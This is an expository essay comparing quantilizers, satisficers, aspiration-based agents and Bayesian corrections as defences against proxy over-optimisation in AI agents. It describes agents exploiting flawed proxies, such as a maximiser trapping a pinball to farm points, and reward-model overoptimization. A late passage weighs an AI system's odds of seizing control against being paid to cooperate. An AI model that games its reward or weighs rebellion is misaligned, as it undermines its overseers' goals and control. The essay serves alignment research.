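| Heater strength m | Error left with k = 1, the best setting for m = 1 | Error left with k = 2/3, the best worst case for m from 0.5 to 2.5 |
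|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 2.50 | 1.33 |

The robust setting doesn't correct perfectly at the expected strength, but it works throughout the stated range. This is a good answer to the claim that optimisation is inherently fragile. It also challenges the case for fixed rules, because the people who write them make assumptions about the plant too and may never write them down. But the robust controller fails at a strength of 3.5, which the designer didn't allow for. A cautious guess of k = 0.5 would have worked at that strength, although it corrects a weak heater more slowly.

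In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Esfahani and Malek make a similar proposal for software. They consider a rescue robot with 16 possible configurations, where the usual method estimates the utility of each and picks the highest. If the estimates are uncertain, the highest one can grossly overestimate what the robot will achieve. Suppose all 16 configurations have a true utility of 50, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will then average nearly 59. Esfahani and Malek would redefine the best configuration to account for both the most likely utility and how much better or worse the result could be.

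### From wrong models to wrong goals

Doyle's result, the dead zone and robust control all deal with wrong models of the plant. When Doyle's regulator fails, the instruments show growing deviations and a rise in the quantity it was meant to minimise. When a university department over-optimises its publication count, the count rises as planned, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Engineers can measure an actuator and put a sensible range around its strength, but they have no comparable test of a proxy unless they can measure some of the true utility.

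Esfahani and Malek list simplified and outdated models as sources of uncertainty, and separately list users' difficulty in expressing what they want. They note that a probability distribution often can't represent this last source, because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and not from random variation. A designer could still use a range, but only for a factor they had thought of, such as customers' distrust of the outside login service. If that distrust might lower the value of switching by anywhere from 0 to 10 units, switching is worth between 18.5 and 28.5, and a cautious optimiser would choose the restart, which is worth 24.

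Doyle's example suggests that a result finely tuned to one description can be very sensitive to small errors in that description. The same may well be true of descriptions of goals, but his proof covers only feedback in a physical system. The dead zone only partly applies to proxies, because it works when the disturbance has a known limit, whereas the gap between a proxy and true utility can widen as an agent pushes the proxy higher.

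Of the fixed rules used in engineering, a short list of permitted actions applies most directly to proxy over-optimisation. Software that can only restart components can do only limited damage, whether its model or its goal is wrong. It is much harder to restrict a general-purpose agent this way, because nobody can list in advance every useful action it might need to take.

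## The case for limiting optimisation in AI agents

Designers who can't list a general-purpose agent's useful actions in advance may still be able to describe them statistically. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* that uses such a description. Its *base distribution* gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the same job would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

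MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the quantilizer design in 2015, gives the example of an AI system built to cure cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser would do this if it scored best on the proxy. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, because people hardly ever fight cancer that way and the plan therefore has very little probability in the base distribution.

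The number q controls the optimisation pressure. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes close to maximising, but only over actions that the base distribution includes.

### Why the harm has a limit

The top fraction q of the distribution has a total probability of q. To pick from it at random, the agent ignores all other actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. An action with base probability D(a) therefore ends up with a probability of either zero or D(a)/q, unless several actions tie at the cut-off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides what is left among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so each gets somewhat less than D(a)/q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

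Now let h(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy misses, where h(a) is never negative. Let k be the average of this hidden harm over the base distribution. Then

quantilizer's expected hidden harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × h(a) = k/q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

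The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or which actions cause it, so it is unusually well suited to a misspecified proxy, whose faults the designers don't know. They only need reason to believe that k is small. If the base distribution describes people doing an ordinary job, the designers may have years of experience to base that belief on.

Taylor also showed that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score possible if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. It gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows and the rest none. Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it can choose an action only if that action appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's base probability. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both have a limit of 10, but the chosen action ranks on average at about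 the 91st percentile of the base distribution with best-of-10 and at the 95th with the quantilizer.

### A satisficer with a trusted source of options

A quantilizer seems to need a ranking of every possible action, but a simple satisficer can do the same job without one. Let an agent draw actions one at a time from the base distribution and accept the first whose proxy score reaches a threshold. Let q be the share of draws that pass. The agent accepts a particular passing action on its first draw with probability D(a). It accepts that action on the second draw with probability (1 − q) × D(a), because the first draw must have failed, and so on. The total is

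D(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = D(a)/q

Simon's rule is to take the first acceptable option. If the options come at random from a trusted source, this rule chooses each option with the same probability as a quantilizer with the same cutoff, so Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers also applies to it.

A designer who chooses q knows the limit on harm in advance, but one who chooses a threshold may not know how many actions will pass. The three-response example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how much this can matter. The good response scores 0.62, and the odd one, which appears 2 per cent of the time, scores 0.64. With a threshold of 0.62, just over half of draws pass and the average true acceptability is 0.88, higher than for best-of-n with any number of draws in the earlier table. With a threshold of 0.63, only the odd response passes. The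 agent keeps drawing until that response appears, which takes about 50 draws on average, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

A cap on the number of draws prevents this. If the agent gives up and does nothing after 20 draws, no action can become more than 20 times as likely as it is in a single draw, however high the threshold is.

### One exploit among a thousand actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely actions. For 999 of them, true value equals the proxy score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining action is an exploit with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −50.

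| Rule | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first draw | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0.33% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Threshold of 0.99 | 9.1% | 1.09 | −3.6 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −31 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the exploit passes along with about 300 ordinary actions, whose average value is 0.85. The average true value of the actions that pass is therefore (300 × 0.85 − 50)/301, or 0.68. A threshold of 0.9 raises the average value of the ordinary actions by only 0.10 but triples the chance of choosing the exploit, which cancels the whole benefit of selection.

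The best threshold, c, is about 0.68, which solves the rule for costly search, (1 − c)²/2 = 0.05. The 0.05 is the expected loss from drawing again, because each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the exploit, which the agent would accept. Faster computers reduce the cost of computation but not this loss, so a more powerful agent that draws from the same distribution has no reason to raise its threshold. This answers the worry that satisficing turns into maximising once computers can search quickly.

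But the designer has to know roughly how bad the exploit is. If its true value were −5, the best threshold would be about 0.9. If it were −500, any threshold above zero would make the result worse, and even a random draw would have a slightly negative expected value.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related worry, that q gives people a "knob to turn" for better apparent performance. They could keep turning it, at growing risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Testing might not prevent this. In the example, a developer who tried the 0.9 threshold fifty times and measured true value each time would have about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the exploit. The average true value would then be about 0.95, compared with about 0.85 for the safer threshold, and the developer would probably wrongly choose 0.9.

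The KL penalty that Wang and colleagues describe, the usual restraint on language models, works differently because KL divergence is an average, which can stay small while one rare action becomes much more likely. The solution to the training objective with this penalty multiplies each action's base probability by e^(score/β), where β is the size of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.25, the KL divergence in the example is 1.18, slightly less than the 1.20 that the 0.7 threshold gives, but the agent chooses the exploit 18 per cent of the time and its average true value is −8.5.

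The proxy in the example is still worth using, because it raises average true value by half when the agent optimises it weakly, although optimising it fully is ruinous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls its general result of this kind "Goldilocks' Law". In that paper's model, designers would typically have to supply an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward to make full optimisation safe, but a proxy built from very few bits can be useful if the agent optimises it less strongly.

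Now suppose that the agent stops drawing from the base distribution and instead searches for actions similar to those that have scored well on the proxy. Exploits rise to 5 per cent of the candidates. The threshold of 0.7 now gives an average true value of about −6.7, because nearly 15 per cent of the accepted actions are exploits. Taylor's bound still holds for the new source of candidates, but the average hidden harm in that source is 2.6, fifty times what it was. The threshold therefore protects the agent only as long as something else keeps exploits rare among the candidates. Most AI systems would rely on a learned model of human behaviour for this, and that model may have exploitable errors of its own.

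### When the guarantee holds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reached a similar threshold rule by studying agents that move between states, a few of which are *corrupt*, meaning that the reward the agent observes there differs from the true reward. They proved that an agent maximising observed reward can lose almost all the reward available, even if only two states are corrupt. A more careful agent, which treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, can also lose almost all of it if it has no way to tell which states are corrupt.

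Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is at least δ. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If a share ε of the states is corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of all states passes the threshold, the agent's expected true reward is at least

δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ))

A low δ accepts mediocre states, and a high δ leaves so few acceptable states that corrupt ones may dominate. When one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97, and the agent gives up at most about 0.06 of the reward. The threshold can be this high because the true reward of a corrupt state is never below 0. In the example with a thousand actions, the best threshold would rise to about 0.96 if the exploit had a true value of 0 instead of −50.

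The benefit of randomising also depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others all lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time, while one that picks a state at random ends up there half the time. The same problem arises with whole plans, since a thousand plans may all get their high score from one fault in the proxy. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that checks where each plan's reward comes from, but say it is impractical because it needs far too much data and computation.

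Limits of this kind give little protection when the outputs a proxy overrates are common from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same small set of outputs. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation pressure grows, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while a method that limits how far the probabilities can shift ends at 0.60. The other proxy overrates an output that the system can easily reach from the start. With this proxy, the bounded method lowers true reward to 0.04, while the proxy score is 0.87. In Taylor's terms, k was already large, so a limit of k/q is weak.

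Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out more exactly when quantilizing is the best choice. In Carey's model, an action's true performance is its proxy score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent also has human demonstrations, whose average hidden reward is at least −k. This assumes that a teacher who forgets to mention a danger will usually still avoid it when demonstrating the job. Carey judged each strategy by its performance in the worst case consistent with these assumptions.

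| What designers know about the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has an upper limit but may be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing |
| It has a lower limit but may be arbitrarily good | Maximising the proxy or imitating people |
| It has no limit in either direction | Imitating people |

The upper limit matters because hidden benefits can conceal hidden harms. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden reward of +100 and the other half have −100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half and gets −100 every time. MIRI lists as a known weakness of the design that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Many important decisions, such as starting a company or publishing research, may have consequences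 this extreme.

If the hidden loss can never exceed some amount c, quantilizing doesn't improve the guarantee. In the worst case, every action a quantilizer might choose loses c, so choosing the action with the highest proxy score would be better. Imitation is better still when k is small enough. Quantilizing therefore makes most sense where the proxy tends to overestimate true utility and the worst mistakes are very bad, which is how people who worry about over-optimisation usually picture the problem.

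### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, so an agent that makes many choices can satisfy it at every step and still make a harmful sequence of choices far more likely. Suppose a lock with a six-digit code must stay closed, and an agent's base distribution picks digits at random. It would open the lock once in a million tries. If the agent instead chooses each digit as a 0.1-quantilizer, with a proxy that scores the correct digit highest, it picks the correct digit every time and always opens the lock. Each correct digit becomes ten times likelier, so the whole code becomes a million times likelier. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete codes would open the lock at most once in 100,000 tries.

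Choosing whole plans is safer but requires the agent to compare enormous numbers of them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise for problems with a finite number of states. It treats hidden harm as an unknown penalty that adds up step by step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best restrained policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption that harm adds up is reasonable for a robot that might break a plate at any moment, but it fails for the lock, where all the harm comes with the sixth correct digit.

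Small risks can add up to serious harm over many decisions. If an ordinary action causes a disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in 10,000 decisions, a number that a busy software agent could reach in a day.

### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games, giving each a proxy that a maximiser could exploit:

- In *Mountain Car*, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy rewards being far to the right at each moment, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish.
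- In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot has to travel forwards without falling. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In *Video Pinball*, the proxy is the score in the game. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and collected points, and true performance subtracts a penalty for this trick.

Carey built a quantilizer by ranking recordings of human play by proxy score, keeping the top fraction q and training a neural network to imitate those. Carey had 901 recordings for Mountain Car, about 3,800 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For comparison, Carey trained one network to imitate all the recordings and used reinforcement learning to train another agent to maximise the proxy.

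The quantilizers achieved higher true performance than the maximisers in all three games, even in Mountain Car and Hopper, where the hidden reward has no limit and quantilizers have no theoretical guarantee.

Plain imitation was harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger values of q did about the same as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

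The theory gave the most reason to expect good results in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where its guarantee applies. A shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing results. The top 1 per cent of recordings is about 38 for Hopper but only about 4 for Video Pinball, which is too few for a network to learn much from. Hopper's proxy was also helpful, because people who leaned further forward tended to play better. The theory assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top of a known distribution, but these networks only approximated this from examples.

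The experiments support quantilizing a bad proxy rather than maximising it, but they don't give much reason to use the proxy at all. A developer with good demonstrations could have ignored the proxy and done as well or better in two of the three games. The case for quantilizing is stronger when imitation isn't good enough, for instance when the developer wants results that people rarely achieve.

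### Aiming for a target range

A quantilizer still treats a higher proxy score as better, but limits how hard it pursues one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues designed agents that don't try to raise any score. The user picks one or more measures and a set of acceptable values, called the *aspiration set*. For example, the user can specify that apples and oranges together must number ten and cost at most one euro each. The agent chooses its actions so that the expected totals fall inside this set, and doesn't treat twelve pieces of fruit as better than ten.

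The agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. With a single measure, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach.
2. It picks a candidate action on any grounds it likes, including safety.
3. If the target lies within the range for that action, it takes the action and keeps the target.
4. If not, it picks a second action that misses on the other side, and chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that put the average on target.
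5. It repeats this in the next state, with a target suited to the action it took.

Suppose an agent's target is an average of ten jars of honey. It prefers the local shop, but the shop has only nine jars and the wholesaler sells at least twelve. The agent goes to the shop with a probability of two thirds and otherwise buys twelve jars from the wholesaler, which gives (2/3) × 9 + (1/3) × 12 = 10. With several measures, the ranges of possible results become regions with many corners, and the agent replaces each region with a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two measures. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any target within these shapes, provided the model is correct.

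The main attraction is the freedom that a modest target leaves. A maximiser usually has one best plan, or a few equally good ones, and must follow it even if it is dangerous. Many plans can bring home ten jars of honey, so the agent can choose among them on grounds that have nothing to do with honey. Dima and colleagues suggest several:

- *Low variance.* An agent asked for an average temperature of 20 degrees could produce 0 degrees half the time and 40 degrees the other half. Preferring predictable totals discourages this.
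- *Low disordering potential.* This measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it broke down. When every action has a certain outcome, it equals the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. An agent that avoids high values would avoid, for instance, taking control of machinery it doesn't need.
- *Closeness to a default policy*, such as one learned from watching people do the job, measured by KL divergence.

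They advise against maximising any of these safety measures, since each can be a flawed proxy too. The agent should combine the measures and choose an action at random, with better-rated actions more likely to be chosen. Like Taylor, they think that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself protective, because an action chosen this way is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

The design is related to satisficing but goes further. If a user asks for "at least ten", the agent begins as a satisficer, so the highest possible total is still acceptable. As the agent acts, its range of acceptable totals tends to narrow, and later ranges may exclude the maximum.

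Dima and colleagues support the design mainly with proofs. Their numerical experiments examine how much computation it needs, and they report only preliminary results from versions that learn by trial and error. The guarantee covers only the chosen measures, so an agent that steals ten jars has met its target unless one of its safety criteria counts against theft.

An upper limit can be very effective when exploits score unusually high. Among the thousand actions, a satisficer that accepted only scores between 0.7 and 1 would reject the exploit, which scores 2, and its average true value would rise from 0.68 to 0.85. It would not reject an exploit that scored 0.9. Dima and colleagues' agent limits only the average score, so it could still choose the exploit some of the time and offset it with low-scoring actions. If it paired the exploit with an action that scores 0.4, it could choose the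 exploit up to 37.5 per cent of the time and keep its expected score at or below 1, and only the safety criteria could prevent this.

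## The case for maximising a better objective

Quantilizers, thresholds and target ranges restrict what an agent does with a faulty proxy without changing the proxy. Defenders of optimisation would rather fix the proxy. In their view, a maximiser goes wrong because it treats a rough estimate of value as exact. If it allowed for error in the estimate, it could still choose the best option.

### The optimizer's curse

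Suppose a company compares three projects without knowing that all of them are worth exactly zero. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a company that always picks the best-looking project will be disappointed by that much on average. With ten projects, the average disappointment is 1.54. The rescue robot whose best-looking configuration scored nearly 59 instead of 50 had the same problem.

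Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that applies to any unbiased estimates. The company chooses the project with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best project. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the best project's, so the company overestimates the chosen project by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Because the estimates are unbiased, the error for the best project averages zero, and the average error for the chosen project therefore can't be below zero.

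The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and its average disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent combines each estimate with a *prior*, which is what it believed about such options beforehand. Let an option's proxy score be its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. If true values have standard deviation σ_V and errors have standard deviation σ_X, then

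expected true value = proxy × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The fraction is below 1, so the correction shrinks every score towards the average. If σ_V and σ_X are equal, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. An agent should therefore refuse to give up 3 units of value for it.

But the correction multiplies every score by the same fraction, so it doesn't change their order. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. With both standard deviations at 1, the results are:

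| Rule | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first option | 0 | 0 |
| Take the first that scores at least 1 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Take the best of 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Take the best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

True value keeps rising with optimisation pressure, so a threshold here saves some searching but prevents no harm and gives up value. It doesn't prevent disappointment either, since the satisficer in the second row gets half the value its score predicted. Marks (2013) calls this *The Satisficer's Curse*: an agent that accepts options because their estimates pass a threshold will systematically overvalue them.

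Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied the same formula to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They noted that if independent noise of this kind were the proxy's only fault, true reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments true reward eventually fell, so either the noise was of a different kind or the proxy had other faults. One possible explanation is heavy-tailed error, in which very large mistakes are not especially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty does not fix this problem.

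### When some scores are less reliable

Shrinkage becomes more useful when the errors differ in size. Suppose a traveller compares three hotels by their average guest rating, measured in points above a typical hotel. True quality has a variance of 4. A single guest's rating has an error variance of 12, so the average of n guests' ratings has an error variance of 12/n.

| Guests who rated the hotel | Average rating | Error variance | Fraction kept | Expected true quality |
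|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the hotels. A satisficer who required a rating of at least 5 would book the first hotel, the worst of the three in expectation, and one who accepted 3 might book any of them.

This matters for AI because a reward model is probably least reliable on outputs unlike those that people judged. A maximiser that allowed for this would give less credit to the strange, high-scoring options that worry advocates of satisficing, and could still optimise fully among familiar ones.

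More generally, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected true value, given everything it knows, does at least as well on average as an agent that follows any other rule with the same knowledge. In the earlier example of a thousand actions with one exploit, the best threshold gave an average true value of 0.68. If the designers knew that ordinary actions never score above 1, they could tell the agent to treat any higher score as a sign of an exploit. The agent could then take the best ordinary action, worth about 1.

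### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply Bayesian reasoning to the objective itself. In their example, a designer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise crossing it, and a robot that optimises this reward as written may drive through it.

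Their robot treats Alice's reward as a clue to what she wants. It starts with a set of candidate true rewards and a prior probability for each. For each candidate, it works out how good the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces on her training maps would be if that candidate were the true reward. It assumes that

probability of writing this reward ∝ e^(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

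where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into new probabilities for the candidates. Since the training maps contain no lava, candidates that differ only in how they value lava explain Alice's choice equally well. The robot therefore knows that she cares about grass but remains unsure about lava.

Uncertainty about the reward for crossing lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses lava, the way round takes 8, and each step has a reward of −1. The robot gives equal probability to crossing lava being worth −20, 0 or 20. The direct route is then worth −4 on average and the way round −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise its reward under the worst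 of the candidate reward functions it samples. The direct route then scores −24 and the way round still scores −8, so the robot goes round.

In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps, these robots entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to label lava. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

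A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't think of will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

### Asking several reward models

For language models, the usual way to find out where a proxy is unreliable is to train several and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Here is how the rules might treat two responses:

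| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The mean favours the odd response, while the two cautious rules favour the ordinary one.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. Using best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, though the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made performance significantly worse. So the better objective still needed a restraint under reinforcement learning, but a much weaker one.

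Three years later, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula:

corrected reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β). A developer who picks one of the rules is therefore making an assumption about the shape of the uncertainty. The variance penalty also helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real errors, and an estimate of variance from five models is itself typically off by about 71 per cent.

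Errors that all the models share are a more serious problem. If every model overrates flattery by the same amount, they agree perfectly and the penalty is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone, because the same scores would appear if the response were as good as the models rate it. Adding more models doesn't help much either. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

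variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60 per cent of its original size, and a thousand reduce it only to about 50 per cent.

Afrin and Shihab also used five judges to pick answers to school maths problems from 32 attempts by a weak language model. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct attempt. Using the plain mean gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of all the problems, the best single judge 7.5 per cent, and the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules 10.8 per cent each. No rule was clearly better than the mean, so the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules may not carry over to other settings, though this was one small test with few correct answers.

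Ensembles are still the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to the survey of methods in *RewardUQ* (2026). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises responses whose internal features are unusual for the language model as it was before reward training. This penalty could catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares, if the error occurs on unusual responses.

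### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

Another way to improve an objective is to make each extra unit of a good thing count for less than the one before. Suppose a researcher divides ten hours between writing (x) and checking (y), and the true value of the work is √x + √y. The best split is five hours each, which gives a true value of 4.47. Suppose also that a proxy gives writing twice the weight it should have. If the proxy is 2x + y, a researcher who maximises it spends all ten hours writing, and the true value is 3.16. If the proxy is 2√x + √y, the researcher writes for eight hours and checks for two, and the true value is 4.24. The weights are wrong in both cases, but including diminishing returns in the proxy reduces the loss from 1.31 to 0.23.

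Diminishing returns can't help with something that the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, the agent raised happiness until no beauty was left. A proxy with diminishing returns to happiness would still rise with every extra unit, so the agent would produce the same outcome.

Diminishing returns also change how an agent treats gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation, proposes training AI systems to value resources such as money and computing power in this way. The suggested utility of wealth w is

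u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets the degree of risk aversion. With w in dollars and α = 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.33, and an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility of 0.32, so the agent takes the $40.

The purpose is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI system whose goals have turned out wrong. Suppose the system gives itself a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of everything, and a 51 per cent chance of being paid as promised if it cooperates. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand about 98 per cent of the universe to cooperate, or half of it if payment were certain. With α = 0.01, a promise of $394 is enough, because $394 provides a utility of 0.98 and utility can never exceed 1.

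This arrangement works only while the system assigns a higher probability to being paid than to rebelling successfully, so it fails for a system that is nearly certain to win. Too much risk aversion is also a problem because an extremely cautious agent would choose a nearly certain theft of $10 over working for a likely $394.

In a reply to a reader, one of the proposal's co-authors at Forethought contrasted it with quantilizers. A risk-averse agent of this kind still maximises expected utility, whereas the co-author considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem. But the proposal doesn't correct a proxy. An agent with a bad goal still pursues it, and only avoids long shots at achieving it.

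### Where the error model comes from

Satisficers reply that all these corrections require knowledge that designers may not have. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which needs probability distributions for true values and errors, and then asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" Inverse reward design has the same difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, and that their simple model of designers' mistakes leaves out systematic bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a prior over true rewards.

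Statisticians can partly solve this problem by estimating the prior from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use such *hierarchical* methods. For example, if hotel ratings have a variance of 5 and their errors have a variance of 1, true quality must have a variance of about 4. But this method requires knowing the size of the errors, which for a proxy usually means measuring true utility in at least some cases.

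The optimizer's curse can return when the error model is wrong. Suppose the traveller mistakenly thinks that the first hotel's single rating is as reliable as an average of three. That hotel's expected quality then appears to be 3, the highest of all, so the traveller books the worst hotel. An agent that searches through thousands of options will tend to pick those whose errors it has most underestimated.

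The assumption that errors are independent of true value is just as important. Suppose the sellers of poor products put the most work into their sales pitches. If true values have a variance of 1, errors a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5, the fraction in the shrinkage formula becomes (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25. A higher score now indicates a worse product, even though the errors are not extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that, without independence, optimising a proxy can do harm even when large errors are very rare.

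Ben-Haim prefers robust satisficing, which needs no prior for true values. With noisy estimates, the agent picks the option with the highest

robustness = (estimate − requirement) / typical size of the error

If the traveller requires a quality of at least 1, the three hotels have a robustness of 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, so the traveller books the third, as with shrinkage. If the requirement is 4, only the first hotel has any robustness. The rule still depends on the relative sizes of the errors, so a traveller who misjudged them could again book the wrong hotel.

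Defenders of optimisation can fairly point out that thresholds and quantilizers need assumptions too. As in Simon's regress, everyone eventually relies on something they haven't checked. But a quantilizer's designer needs to know only the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour, whereas a Bayesian maximiser needs a sound estimate of the error for every option it might choose, including options nobody has tried. *Embedded Agency* similarly distinguishes ordinary noise, which is the easiest fault to correct, using Bayes' rule, from a proxy's sudden breakdown at its extremes, which is harder to anticipate.

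### Neth's dilemma

Neth doubts that anyone can supply an objective good enough to maximise. A *broad* utility function includes everything that matters, so it might be right, but it is too complicated to write down and use. A *narrow* one, such as income, is easy to write down but leaves things out. In the model Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, maximising a narrow proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the agent can always trade a little more of that feature for one the proxy includes.

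Designers might be able to avoid the problem by not writing a utility function at all. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth replies that consistency doesn't guarantee good aims, since an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function.

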